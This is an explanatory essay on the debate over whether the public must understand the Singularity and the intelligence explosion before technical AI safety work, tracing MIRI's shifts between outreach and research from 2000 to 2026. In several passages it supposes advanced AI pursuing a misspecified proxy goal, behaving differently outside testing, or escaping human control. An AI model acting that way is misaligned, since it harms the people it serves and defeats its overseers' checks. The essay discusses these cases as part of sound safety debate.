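# Explaining the Singularity to the Public Before Solving Technical AI Safety: The Arguments For and Against

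## What does it mean to say that the public must understand the Singularity first?

The Singularity is the predicted point at which machines smarter than humans change the world faster than humans can foresee. People who expect it and fear it could go badly have disagreed for over twenty years about what should happen before it. On the public-first view, general audiences must understand why AI might improve very suddenly before technical work on safety can succeed or be of any use. On the research-first view, scarce money, time and talent should go to the technical problems before public explanation. The two views are hard to compare, largely because people mean different things by "the public" and by "first".

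### The Singularity and the intelligence explosion

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He called this point a "singularity" because existing models of the world would stop working there. He described four possible routes to it: AI, large computer networks that "wake up", links between people and computers close enough to make the users superhuman, and biological improvements to the brain. On every route, something more intelligent than people would take over driving progress, including progress in intelligence itself.

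The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the word to many more readers with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He defined it as a future period of technological change so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life (quoted in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*). He emphasises exponential growth across many technologies, and humans becoming mostly technological themselves. Transpolitica also notes that Singularity University, a teaching organisation, uses the word for milder changes, like the disruption digital photography brought to film. A person could therefore know "the Singularity" well without ever having heard that machines might escape human control. Those who want the public to understand it usually mean the intelligence explosion, a narrower idea. This is a rapid rise in AI capability that happens because AI systems do the work of improving AI.

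That idea comes from the statistician I. J. Good. The argument of Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, runs as follows:

1. Suppose that someone builds an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So the ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
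4. Those machines could design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

The first three steps are little more than a definition and its consequences. The fourth also assumes that machines get better at finding improvements at least as fast as improvements get harder to find. Some people who accept the rest of the argument dispute this assumption.

Good opened his paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In a passage that Vinge quotes, he added that people would never have to invent anything else, provided the machine was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it. Vinge thought Good had not followed this through, because such a machine would not be humanity's tool any more than humans are the tools of rabbits.

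The intelligence explosion is a mechanism and the Singularity is its supposed result, but either could occur without the other. Vinge's biological route would lead to the Singularity without any machine improving itself, and a fast rise in AI capability might level off before the world became impossible to predict.

### Technical AI safety

Technical AI safety is research on making AI systems do what people intend and on checking that they do. Suppose a designer wants a machine to make people happy. Happiness is hard to measure, so the designer has the machine maximise the number of smiling faces instead. This works well enough while the machine is weak, because the easiest way to get a smile is to please somebody. A very powerful machine has other ways to produce smiling faces, and in the extreme case it fills the universe with them and leaves nobody happy.

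Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), raised this case in October 2013 at a meeting that MIRI (2014) later summarised. MIRI is a non-profit that has moved between outreach and research more than once since 2000 (MIRI, 2024). Two guests at the meeting found this whole class of failure implausible: Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student in computer science, and Dario Amodei, then a biophysicist and later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic.

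An obvious fix is to have the machine learn what people value and pursue that. Bill Hibbard, a retired computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, defended something like this in the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work.) He argued that a machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity is intelligent enough to learn human values. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute (later renamed MIRI), agreed that it could learn them but replied that "capability does not imply motivation". A machine might know what people want and still pursue something else, and he did not think anyone knew how to give it the right motive. Hibbard agreed that any hand-written list of values would be inaccurate. He expected statistical learning to do better, as it had in language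 processing, where decades of hand-written grammar rules had worked poorly.

Checking is difficult for a different reason. In *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Open Philanthropy's transcript of the 2013 meeting, Yudkowsky considers a system that has behaved well ten thousand times in simulation and then acts once in the real world. The real-world action does not come from the same distribution as the simulations, so a statistical guarantee based on them may not cover it. Steinhardt doubts that a system that had worked so often would suddenly propose something disastrous, because robust systems do not rely on any single part to make their decisions. They were discussing hypothetical systems, and AI methods have changed a great deal since, but researchers still have to set the right goal and test for conditions they cannot reproduce beforehand.

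### Whom to tell, and how

In this dispute, "the public" often includes groups with very different powers. Members of the general public can vote, protest and donate small sums. Decision-makers (officials, their advisers, company leaders and large donors) can write rules or pay for research directly. AI researchers can change what they build or stop building it.

Writers switch between audiences without saying so. *MIRI strategy*, a post on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, urged MIRI to make a non-technical document its top priority and spoke of reaching a million people. Yet it proposed testing the document on a management consultant and an entrepreneur worth $20 million, both possible donors. One reply objected that MIRI had yet to convince many AGI researchers, and that this should worry it more than the opinion of a non-technical audience. Muehlhauser had made a similar point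 to Hibbard. He thought that a select few people did the most promising work on AGI, and that changing a few minds might delay key insights by years or decades. His precedents were Joseph Rotblat, who left the Manhattan Project on grounds of conscience, and Leo Szilard, who turned from physics to molecular biology. This kind of persuasion doesn't require reaching the public, but it does require a suitable tone. In MIRI's *Conversation with Jacob Steinhardt* (2014), one speaker suggests that MIRI might make its message less alien to academics, who have most of the relevant talent.

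More recently, Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, again grouped laypeople with policymakers. Gabriel Alfour, who devised the lobbying plan of the campaign group ControlAI, argues that most people in both groups have never heard of the risk of extinction from superintelligent AI. He says policy organisations wrongly act as if the difficulty were persuading them. Even if he is right about both groups, the remedies differ, because a campaigner can meet legislators one at a time but cannot do that with an electorate.

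Outreach can also be direct, telling people about the risk from superintelligent AI, or indirect, spreading ideas that prepare them for the argument, such as careful reasoning or effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. MIRI has favoured each at different times. In *2013 in Review*, it planned to put more effort into indirect outreach in 2014 than it had the year before. A decade later, in its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) chose to be "direct and blunt and honest", partly because so many other organisations were already offering a watered-down message. The two methods can overlap. Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan novel, which teaches habits of reasoning, is indirect outreach, but a commenter on *MIRI strategy* suggested that Harry should destroy the world with an AI at the end, so that readers could then learn that the same might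 happen in their own world.

The argument for preparing people rests on inferential distance, the number of unfamiliar steps between what a listener already believes and the conclusion. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Expecting Short Inferential Distances*, offered an evolutionary explanation of why speakers underestimate it. Early humans lived in bands of at most 200 people who shared nearly all their background knowledge, so a speaker rarely had to explain more than one new concept. People still explain this way, going back one step when they need to go back two or more, and the listener, hearing an unsupported claim, concludes that the speaker is crazy. A listener who thinks of AI as office software must accept several ideas before the danger makes sense: that machines could outdo people at research, that this includes AI research, that each improvement could then speed up the next, and that a cleverer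 machine need not share human aims.

Commenters on *MIRI strategy* already disagreed about how long that distance is in practice. One argued that pamphlets work for wells in Africa but would not work for MIRI. Another asked whether readers had not themselves been won over by a short paragraph by I. J. Good, and the post itself reports that someone was converted in about twenty minutes of conversation. These are anecdotes from people already on a forum about the subject, who may have had fewer steps to take than most.

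### Three readings of "first"

Strict order is the claim that technical work cannot succeed, or that nobody will use it, until the public understands. One clear case of a safety method that worked, and that AI developers adopted, while the public knew nothing of an intelligence explosion would seriously weaken this claim. Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach* comes close to strict order by calling a mass global movement essential to safe AGI. But safe AGI could require both a movement and technical work without requiring the movement to come first.

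To say that the public must understand the Singularity first is to claim that the next dollar or hour does more good in outreach than in research. *MIRI strategy* argues that a convincing explanation can reach a million people and bring in funding, while a new theorem is just one theorem. Such claims go out of date because the next dollar of outreach does less good as the easiest audiences hear the message. When MIRI (2013) explained why it would invest much less in public outreach, it credited its earlier efforts with bringing its mission to thousands of people and doubted only that more of the same had high marginal value.

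On the complement reading, different people do outreach and research at the same time. This fits MIRI's other reason for cutting back on outreach in 2013, which was that research centres at Oxford and Cambridge had begun their own, with a prestige MIRI said it could not match. That is a good reason for one institute to stop doing outreach, but not for everyone to stop. On this reading, "first" refers mainly to what each organisation does best rather than to the field as a whole.

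Evidence for one reading may not support another. Suppose that a charity spends $10,000 on public lectures about the intelligence explosion, that listeners then give it $50,000, and that it uses the money to hire a researcher who solves a safety problem. This supports priority, because spending the $10,000 on lectures funded more research than spending it directly on research would have. It counts against strict order, because the researcher succeeded when almost nobody outside the lectures had heard of the idea. It leaves the complement reading open, because a university might have given the same lectures and raised more. The result also may not support priority for further lectures, if everyone inclined to give has already given.

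In the transcript of the 2013 meeting that Open Philanthropy published, Steinhardt describes a tradeoff between outreach and technical work. Building safety in from the ground up requires the least technical work but much more outreach, because somebody has to persuade developers to do it. With more technical work, developers can add a safety method later. If he is right, outreach and research are partial substitutes, and it makes little sense to ask in general which must come first. But his outreach is aimed at the people who build AI, so someone who believes in a strict order could accept all of this and still insist that voters must understand the Singularity first.

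### The two views at their strongest

The public-first case begins with competition. Vinge argued that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less able, so rivals would favour the more dangerous version. If so, developers won't adopt a safety method unless somebody compels them to. Hibbard argued that once researchers know how to build safe AI, making its designers apply that knowledge is a political problem. He hoped for a movement like those for the environment, consumer safety, civil rights and arms control. If the change comes quickly, as Good's feedback argument suggests it could, people who start learning about it after the first visible damage will learn too late, so the explaining has to come early. *The social alignment problem*, another LessWrong post, compares safety researchers to a bomb-disposal expert who finds a huge bomb, shouts to two passing guards,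 and tries to defuse it alone when they laugh. The bomb turns out to be far more complicated than it looked. The post criticises researchers for giving up on the public before seriously trying to talk to it.

Research-first advocates ask what a convinced public could demand. If nobody knows how to make a machine's goals match people's, a law requiring safe machines cannot specify what developers must do. The public could demand a ban instead, but Vinge's point about competition suggests a ban would fail. Even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it, he wrote, progress would continue, because the advantage of each advance is so compelling that a prohibition only ensures that someone else gets there first. In the 2012 dialogue, Hibbard thought it impossible to slow AI down, even though he wanted a public movement, while Muehlhauser, who was short of researchers,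 thought it very difficult but possible.

The rest of the research-first case concerns who will do the work. Yudkowsky told the 2013 meeting that civilisation did not seem to be handling the problem on its own, and that MIRI's mission was therefore to "just go do it". In the Open Philanthropy transcript, Muehlhauser said he expected that only people trying to build safe systems could answer some strategic questions, and that technical problems attracted able researchers and academic interest more readily than strategy did. He also told Hibbard that he doubted educating the masses would lead them to wise decisions on so complex a matter, and that history suggests it would not. But he conceded in the same passage that well-educated experts may think just as poorly as laymen about these issues, so his doubt is a weak reason for leaving the decisions to experts.

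## Why did the Machine Intelligence Research Institute give up outreach and then return to it?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has held both views, and it published its reasons each time it changed course. Until 2012, MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, put most of its effort into gathering supporters. It then spent about ten years mainly on research, and in 2023 it turned to policymakers and the general public. Its return to outreach was only a partial reversal, because it wanted different things from its listeners in the two periods of outreach.

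### The early appeals and the Singularity Summit

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, wrote in its January 2024 strategy update that the founders wanted smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky then looked into how to make such a machine safe and decided that this assumption was completely wrong. Around 2003, the institute turned to what it called Friendly AI, a machine that keeps humane values while it improves itself.

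Yudkowsky spent the early years telling people directly why this research was important. Some helpful people found his work, but Muehlhauser later wrote for MIRI that the appeals mostly drew people interested in future technology, who did not necessarily reason well. When Yudkowsky gave them a basic argument, such as that a machine can be highly intelligent and still have almost any goal, their replies resembled free association. So he wrote about reasoning itself, first in the Sequences, a long series of LessWrong essays, and then in his fan novel, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. In Muehlhauser's experience, readers who came to improve their thinking were more likely to do something useful once they heard the case about AI.

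The institute continued its direct outreach on a larger scale with the Singularity Summit, a conference it started in 2006. The conference regularly attracted over 800 scientists, entrepreneurs and academics, according to MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, and *TIME* covered it in a front-page article in 2010. The speakers included Kurzweil, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Chalmers, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the economist Robin Hanson. Their opinions differed so much that a visitor could learn a great deal about the future without learning the institute's own argument.

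### The sale of the Summit

In December 2012 the institute sold the Summit to Singularity University. Singularity University (2012) announced that it had also acquired the Singularity Institute's name and web domain, and that it planned to expand the conference to cover energy, medicine, nanotechnology and entrepreneurship. The institute took its present name early in 2013 to avoid confusion between the two organisations. In the 2012 announcement, Muehlhauser remarked that the meaning of "Singularity" had broadened since 2000. By then the word, which the institute had spent years popularising, no longer referred specifically to the institute's subject.

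In the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), Muehlhauser described the change to supporters as "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research." He wrote that the institute had spent twelve years largely building a movement, so that it would have a community of support and a pool of potential researchers. He said this community was now large enough to supply qualified people, if the institute could afford to hire them. The institute therefore put most of the money from the sale into a separate fund for a Friendly AI team. It also sought up to $230,000 more in a winter appeal, half of it from donors who had promised to match other gifts.

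By its April 2013 strategy, after dozens of hours of planning and consultation with more than twenty outside advisers, MIRI had come to doubt the value of more outreach. It could not match the prestige of Oxford, which had recently increased its own outreach, or of Cambridge, which was beginning to do the same. As an example, it pointed to the press coverage that Cambridge's new Centre for the Study of Existential Risk had received in November 2012. MIRI also stopped putting much money into introductory papers, although thousands of people had read them on its website, because Bostrom and others were about to publish longer treatments. Muehlhauser had told Hibbard in 2012 that he doubted educating the masses would lead to wise decisions, but the published strategy does not rely on that view or imply that the public could not understand the subject.

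Muehlhauser's later account of the timing further suggests that the institute didn't cut back because it had learned something new about outreach. It provisionally decided to cut back in mid-2012, when it began negotiating over Singularity University's offer to buy the Summit. If the sale had fallen through, it would have kept running the conference. So it still thought the Summit was worth holding, but apparently valued the money and staff time it would gain from the sale more.

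### What Muehlhauser counted in 2013

At the end of the year, Muehlhauser reviewed the remaining outreach, both direct and indirect. The direct efforts were small, as there was no Summit that year.

| Outreach in 2013 | Audience | Effect, according to Muehlhauser |
|---|---|---|
| New website | 28,613 unique visitors a month, against 14,843 for the old one | Clearly worthwhile |
| Talks at Stanford, Oxford and three technology companies | About 145 people in all, from memory | No specific evidence of new value |
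| Talks at the Effective Altruism Summit | About 50 people | Some donations |
| A relaunch event and a book launch | About 65 and 75 people, mostly close friends of the institute | Contact with existing supporters, but no major press stories |
| *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*, an e-book | 1,379 sales from April to November | Too early to say |
| *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, an e-book | At least 1,240 downloads from September | Too early to say |
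| Two reviews of James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention* | At least 80 sales of Barrat's book | Too early to say |
| Paperbacks of the Harry Potter novel's first 17 chapters | More than 2,500 copies given to schools, universities and companies | Perhaps 100 to 400 people a month went on to read more online |

Newsletter subscriptions rose only from 9,152 to 10,024 over the year. Staff also tried several ways of explaining superintelligence to strangers at networking events, but Muehlhauser thought these efforts had produced negligible value. He concluded that the inferential distance was "just too great" for people who did not already know about effective altruism, applied rationality or global catastrophic risks. He thought the talks at the Effective Altruism Summit had worked better because the inferential distance was smaller for that audience.

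His strongest evidence for indirect outreach came from asking people how they had become involved. He usually asked when he saw someone do something useful to the institute for the first time, such as donate or contribute research. He then traced their involvement back to their first contact with the institute, its close friends or anything that either had produced. The Harry Potter novel had become the most common first contact, followed by the Sequences. The institute therefore planned to give Yudkowsky more time for the novel in 2014, hand out more paperbacks and publish the Sequences as an e-book.

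This is weak evidence for such a general conclusion. It is one director's informal tally, and he doesn't say how many people he asked or how many gave each answer. He also asked only people who had already helped, so a novel with a very large readership could be the most common first contact even if almost none of its readers ever gave money or did research. Counting first contacts also favours whatever people tend to meet early. If someone read the novel at eighteen, heard a talk about the intelligence explosion at twenty and donated the next day, the tally would include only the novel.

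The evidence also lacked control groups. Nobody compared readers of the novel with similar people who had not read it, or tested a direct talk against an indirect one on similar audiences. The people at the Effective Altruism Summit had come to an event about doing good with their money, so they might have donated more than an audience at a technology company regardless of the inferential distance. Muehlhauser called the review personal and qualitative, and warned that data the institute was still gathering might overturn its basic conclusions.

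Muehlhauser measured only whether outreach brought the institute donors and researchers. Even good data on that could not have shown whether listeners came to understand the intelligence explosion or what they would then want a government to do about it.

### Research succeeds, then fails

By June 2014 the institute was more confident in its choice. *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) proposed leaving most public outreach to centres at Oxford and Cambridge, the new Future of Life Institute at MIT, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. MIRI had heard that their success was leading AI researchers to ask what the technical research agenda was and what their students could do about it. MIRI was already writing such an agenda. If the report was accurate, outreach by some groups had created demand for research by another, as the complement reading of "first" would predict. But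 the new interest came from AI researchers, whom Russell had been addressing at their own conferences, so it is weak evidence of how voters would respond to outreach.

The institute also found that newcomers struggled to contribute at its research workshops. The people who had contributed most had read the Sequences, which gave it another reason to publish them as a book. After fourteen months, the institute thought it had "tested and validated" its new focus, though it had mostly judged its research itself.

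In 2017 MIRI began a more ambitious programme, and by default it kept the results private. The programme aimed to find new foundations for AI that people could align with their intentions, without relying on the machine learning methods that other laboratories used. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, reported in *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that it had "largely failed". He did not know whether MIRI had carried out the work badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. Outsiders can hardly settle the question, since they have not seen most of the work.

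Part of the reason for losing hope was that Soares thought the work was moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive and how difficult alignment was. Money was not the problem. In 2020 the institute received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from other donors. The Fund then awarded it another $563,000, and the institute felt secure enough to skip its winter fundraiser.

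This failure did not lead the institute back to outreach. In December 2020 it was considering whether to house a wider range of research, commit to an entirely new approach, or carry over ideas from the failed programme. None of these options involved explaining the danger to the public. The institute spent the next two years looking for better plans and writing up its views, which were very pessimistic. Yudkowsky wrote in late 2021 that he saw no way out "through hard work alone".

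### The surprise of 2023

Yudkowsky gave an interview to the podcast *Bankless* in February 2023, and in March he published an article in *TIME* calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, the computations that produce the most capable AI systems. The article was the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week and led to worried questions at a White House press briefing, according to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024). The institute had not expected this response. Bourgon wrote that many non-specialists had reacted quite reasonably when they first heard about the risk.

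The respected computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also publicly warned about AI, and the heads of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Later in the year Bourgon attended a forum in the US Senate, where the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking those present how likely they thought AI was to lead to doomsday.

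In January 2024 the institute announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. It wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better. Failing that, it wanted them to at least build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to impose a halt later. The purpose of communications was to support this policy work. By April, MIRI (2024) was calling broad public communication and policy change its "new top priority". Bourgon's colleague Lisa Thiergart dissented because she thought the institute had more to offer through research over the longer term. Bourgon thought policy efforts were very unlikely to succeed, but every other plan he knew of looked worse to him.

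The evidence for the new strategy resembles the evidence from 2013. Page views show that people opened an article, and the Senate forum shows that politicians were willing to ask about the subject. Neither shows how many readers accepted the argument or would have supported the moratorium Yudkowsky wanted. The institute also published no comparison with its earlier outreach.

### Which belief changed?

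Three of the institute's beliefs changed at different times between 2012 and 2024. It first became less confident in its own research. In 2014 it called its technical agenda highly tractable. By 2020 it had given up on its main programme and was pessimistic about most of the alternatives other researchers had proposed. By 2024 it thought the whole field was very unlikely to make progress quickly enough.

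The institute also came to expect advanced AI sooner. In its December 2012 newsletter, it wrote of advanced AI arriving at some point in the next hundred years and cautioned that nobody could confidently call it near or far. In an autumn 2023 poll of most of the institute's researchers, the median estimate of the time until AGI was nine years and the mean was 14.6. A hundred-year range and a median are different kinds of estimate, so the change may be smaller than it appears. Bourgon said, though, that the systems released in 2022 and 2023 made some staff even more pessimistic, because they took them as a sign that dangerous AI might need few further advances in method.

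A shorter deadline and worse prospects for research explain why the institute wanted a new plan, but not why it chose to educate the public and pursue treaties, which also takes time. Bourgon wrote that until recently the institute had put more hope in a technical solution, despite the poor progress, because the difficulties of an international agreement were so obvious. It changed direction only after the reactions of 2023 persuaded it that officials and the public might listen. Its 2020 plans suggest that it would otherwise have kept looking for better research.

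The institute may have been right about the public both times. In 2013 its staff were asking strangers to imagine a kind of machine nobody had seen. By 2023 many of their listeners had used ChatGPT, and Bourgon thought its release had widened what many groups were willing to discuss. The institute was also asking less of its audience by then. A voter may only need to believe that AI companies cannot control the machines they are building to support a halt, while a useful researcher must understand why a clever machine need not share human aims and then add something new. So the reactions of 2023 do not show that giving up the Summit was a mistake, and the inferential distance that Muehlhauser met in 2013 may not hold back a campaign for a treaty.

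### The book and the money since

MIRI spent most of 2024 hiring. At the end of that year, it projected $16 million in reserves, enough for just over two years, but did not know whether the people who had paid for its alignment research would also pay for public communication. It thought the new work might be easier to fund because the case for it was simpler and less technical. MIRI argued that superintelligence was likely to kill everyone if people built it before they were ready, and that they were nowhere near ready.

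Yudkowsky and Soares made that case at length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. The book reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list, and interviews with the pair drew millions of views, according to MIRI (2025). Its endorsers included the actor Whoopi Goldberg, the political strategist Steve Bannon and the economist Ben Bernanke. Journalists were divided. The science writer Adam Becker attacked the book in *The Atlantic*, partly because he found the idea of superintelligence vague, and partly because he thought Yudkowsky and Soares had attributed a billionaire's desire for power and resources to machines.

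In *触媒としての人工知能*, the Japanese columnist yomoyomo (2026) recounts Becker's review. He is unsympathetic to predictions of doom, but he still thought the authors had worked hard to reach ordinary readers, with stories about Chernobyl and the Wright brothers, and had kept the book short. He notes that Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel, by comparison, is longer than *War and Peace*.

MIRI reported that members of Congress had told its staff the book had influenced their thinking, and that conversations with policymakers had become more productive, but it said it was too early to assess the book's effect with confidence. It hoped to hire someone in 2026 to measure which arguments and forms of communication worked. MIRI (2025) also posted its appeal for money on the Effective Altruism Forum, where one commenter asked which of its past projects had been clear successes and how it could tell. The institute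 still had no good way to answer that question twelve years after Muehlhauser's review.

The fundraising appeal was MIRI's first in six years. The institute had enough money for another fifteen months and wanted enough for twenty-four. The book had cost far more to produce and promote than it earned. For 2026 MIRI expected to spend about $8 million, with $3.2 million going to outreach and $2.3 million to research, which now included much of its governance work.

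The institute asked for $6 million in its 2025 fundraiser and raised $3.4 million by the deadline. About 350 donors gave $1.8 million of this, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund matched the first $1.6 million. The 195 new donors supplied 38% of what individuals gave. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that early in 2026 an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million. Together with the fundraiser, these gifts roughly tripled the institute's reserves. Moskovitz alone gave more than five times as much as all the individual donors to the fundraiser, so the institute's public outreach still depends heavily on a few rich supporters.

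Since then it has tried many ways of reaching people. In spring 2026 it published an article in *The Hill*, a newspaper about Congress, calling on the US government to lead a global halt. Its staff appeared on Fox News and at a CNBC event for chief executives, and its governance team had six papers accepted for a workshop at a machine learning conference. It also promoted *The AI Doc*, a documentary that features two of its staff but that it did not make. According to figures the film's team gave the institute, the film sold around 80,000 tickets in its first ten days, more than a typical documentary sells in its whole run. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) nevertheless concedes that the film had not reached a critical mass.

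Politicians also seemed to be paying attention. Senator Bernie Sanders travelled to Berkeley to ask Yudkowsky and Soares about the worst that could happen, and released a video of the conversation in March. On the book's first anniversary, Yudkowsky, So8res (Soares's username) and Sabien (2026) recalled in a post of the same title that Representative Brad Sherman had held it up in Congress in January. That autumn MIRI declared that the global conversation on AI had begun. Its researcher Aaron Scher wrote in a policy statement that the institute had been warning about extinction for more than two decades, but the danger had only recently become known in the policy world. If so, the Summits had brought the institute supporters and researchers but made little impression on governments.

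In 2026 the institute launched AI StopWatch, a daily news service that covers jobs, robots and privacy as well as extinction. The institute hopes that readers who have never thought about extinction will come for the other news and then be more willing to consider its long-term worries. Muehlhauser would probably have counted much of this as indirect outreach. But the Sequences and the Harry Potter novel selected for people who wanted to reason better, whereas StopWatch, like the early appeals, starts with whatever already interests people about AI.

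## Can AI be governed without the public understanding an intelligence explosion?

When MIRI went back to the public, it hoped, as Hibbard had, that voters would move governments and that governments would move developers. The argument behind that hope has four premises:

1. Some developers will not use safe methods unless somebody makes them.
2. Making rich developers comply takes political will.
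3. Elected officials supply that will only when voters demand it.
4. Voters demand only what they understand.

If all four are true, some developers will ignore safety research until voters understand the danger. The argument depends heavily on the word "only", because if officials sometimes act without pressure from voters, explaining AI to the public may still help but does not have to come first. The argument also doesn't specify what voters must understand. Someone can want the government to inspect powerful AI systems without having heard that AI might speed up its own improvement. To show that voters must understand the intelligence explosion in particular, the argument needs another premise, that no simpler worry could lead them to demand the same rules.

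### Hibbard's case for a movement

Muehlhauser and Hibbard debated much of this in 2012. Hibbard thought the political problems of AI safety were harder than the technical ones, and compared them to the problem of economic stability. Muehlhauser and a colleague, Anna Salamon, had said that achieving stability was a matter of being smart enough to work out how. Hibbard replied that people largely know how already. Governments can limit how much individuals and banks borrow relative to their own capital, and enforce accounting standards that stop them hiding debt. The hard part is imposing these rules, and he expected the same difficulty once researchers knew how to build safe AI.

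Hibbard also feared that a machine would learn the values of its wealthy and powerful masters and dominate everyone else for their benefit. Technical work on making AI do what its owners intend would not remove this danger and might make it worse. He therefore wanted the public to understand the social issues around AI and to control the technology democratically, so that it would end poverty instead of depriving people of a living.

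Muehlhauser agreed that the politics was very hard, but was not sure whether it was harder than the technical work. Hibbard shared Muehlhauser's doubts about the wisdom of the public and of experts, but replied that the movements he wanted to copy, such as the environmental and civil rights movements, had still achieved some successes.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the public can never handle a complicated subject. It is less convincing about the intelligence explosion, because those movements could usually point to harm that people had already suffered, such as smog or segregation. Hibbard did not explain why they had succeeded or count the movements that failed. He also suggested building the new movement on existing concerns about privacy and about workers whose skills were becoming obsolete. People could join such a movement without knowing anything about an intelligence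 explosion.

Hibbard also wanted more AI experts to discuss the risks on television and in other mass media. He thought they stuck to the benefits because the only risk they considered was AI escaping all human control, which they did not take seriously. He had tried to raise the political risk himself, including in letters to the *New York Times*, but admitted he had not been very effective in reaching the broader culture.

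### Scientists who restrained themselves

If developers adopt safe methods voluntarily, voters matter much less. Molecular biologists did something close to this in the 1970s. MIRI commissioned a history of the episode, *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), to learn whether earlier attempts to deal with a new technology held lessons for AI.

In 1972, Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford joined DNA from a virus that causes cancer to DNA from *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium. The next step was to put the new DNA into live bacteria, but another scientist, Bob Pollack, objected, and Berg dropped the experiment after talking to colleagues. By 1973 a new method had made it far easier to combine DNA from any two organisms, and scientists at a conference voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to examine the risks. A committee under Berg called for a moratorium on some experiments in July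 1974. Everyone kept to it, although some scientists disagreed with it and nobody enforced it. In February 1975 an international meeting at Asilomar, in California, ended the moratorium and drew up safety guidelines. The National Institutes of Health, which paid for most of the research, made the guidelines a condition of funding. Companies followed them voluntarily.

A few molecular biologists understood the danger in 1972, and most of their field understood it by 1974. The public could have learned of it from 1973, when the scientists published their letter to the Academy. Many journalists attended Asilomar, but the participants took little advice from the public or from experts in other fields. Some observers trace public fear of the research to *The Andromeda Strain*, a 1971 film about a deadly microbe, so people may have been afraid without knowing much about the experiments.

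Politics still influenced the scientists, many of whom hoped to avoid outside regulation by regulating themselves. On the last night of the meeting, a law professor, Roger Dworkin, explained what might happen to them and their institutions if their research harmed anyone. Grace reports that this frightened the audience and encouraged them to produce recommendations the next day. The scientists did not need voters to understand DNA, but their fear of legislation may have depended on the public being at least uneasy.

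Asilomar was also an easier case than AI. The moratorium lasted about seven months and covered only some experiments in a small field. The feared organisms turned out to be almost non-existent, so nobody knows how well the guidelines would have contained one. Grace was unsure whether the scientists would have halted a large part of their research if it had looked seriously dangerous. The astronomer Martin Rees suspected that a voluntary agreement would be harder to reach today because of fiercer competition and commercial pressure, both of which are strong in the AI industry.

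An earlier attempt at restraint failed because one person refused to join. The physicist Leo Szilard began to think about releasing nuclear energy in 1933, and the historian Spencer Weart writes that for more than five years he alone concentrated on nuclear energy and secrecy. By early 1939 a handful of physicists shared his concern, and he persuaded many of them to withhold sensitive results. Then Frédéric Joliot-Curie, in Paris, declined to withhold a paper on the neutrons that fission releases. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises Grace's other case study, concludes that Joliot-Curie's paper led several world powers to start nuclear weapons programmes. Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project, but this may have made little difference, because the Germans fell far behind the Americans for other reasons.

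Such cases are rare. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* found six that seemed somewhat similar to AI, including these two. Private actors were more likely to restrain themselves when the risk was salient, the field was small, respected scientists and gatekeepers such as journals supported the effort, and the government looked ready to step in. AI has some of these advantages, but it is no longer a small field, and a company can release a product without a journal's approval.

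AI companies have adopted some safety practices voluntarily. In SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the California legislature found that the major developers were already publishing frameworks for managing dangerous capabilities, but that some did not report consistently or fully enough to protect the public. Publishing a framework is also far from having a safety method that works. Enforcement is therefore plausibly necessary for AI, especially if one careless developer could cause a catastrophe, though it is not necessary for every dangerous technology.

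### Officials who act without voters

After trying to keep fission secret, Szilard joined Albert Einstein in alerting President Roosevelt in 1939 that nuclear weapons were feasible. Roosevelt's administration set up an advisory committee, though according to MIRI, this committee does not appear to have caused the later acceleration of the American programme. The government still built the bomb, at enormous expense, and almost no voters knew about it until August 1945.

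Officials can take drastic action on a technology that only they and their advisers understand, which contradicts the claim that they act only when voters demand it. But building a weapon in wartime is politically easier than restraining rich companies in peacetime, because the companies can lobby, fund campaigns and threaten to move. Muehlhauser suggested in 2012 that governments might treat superintelligence as a weapon of mass destruction. That would bring it under the part of government most used to acting without the public, though he feared it might also start an arms race.

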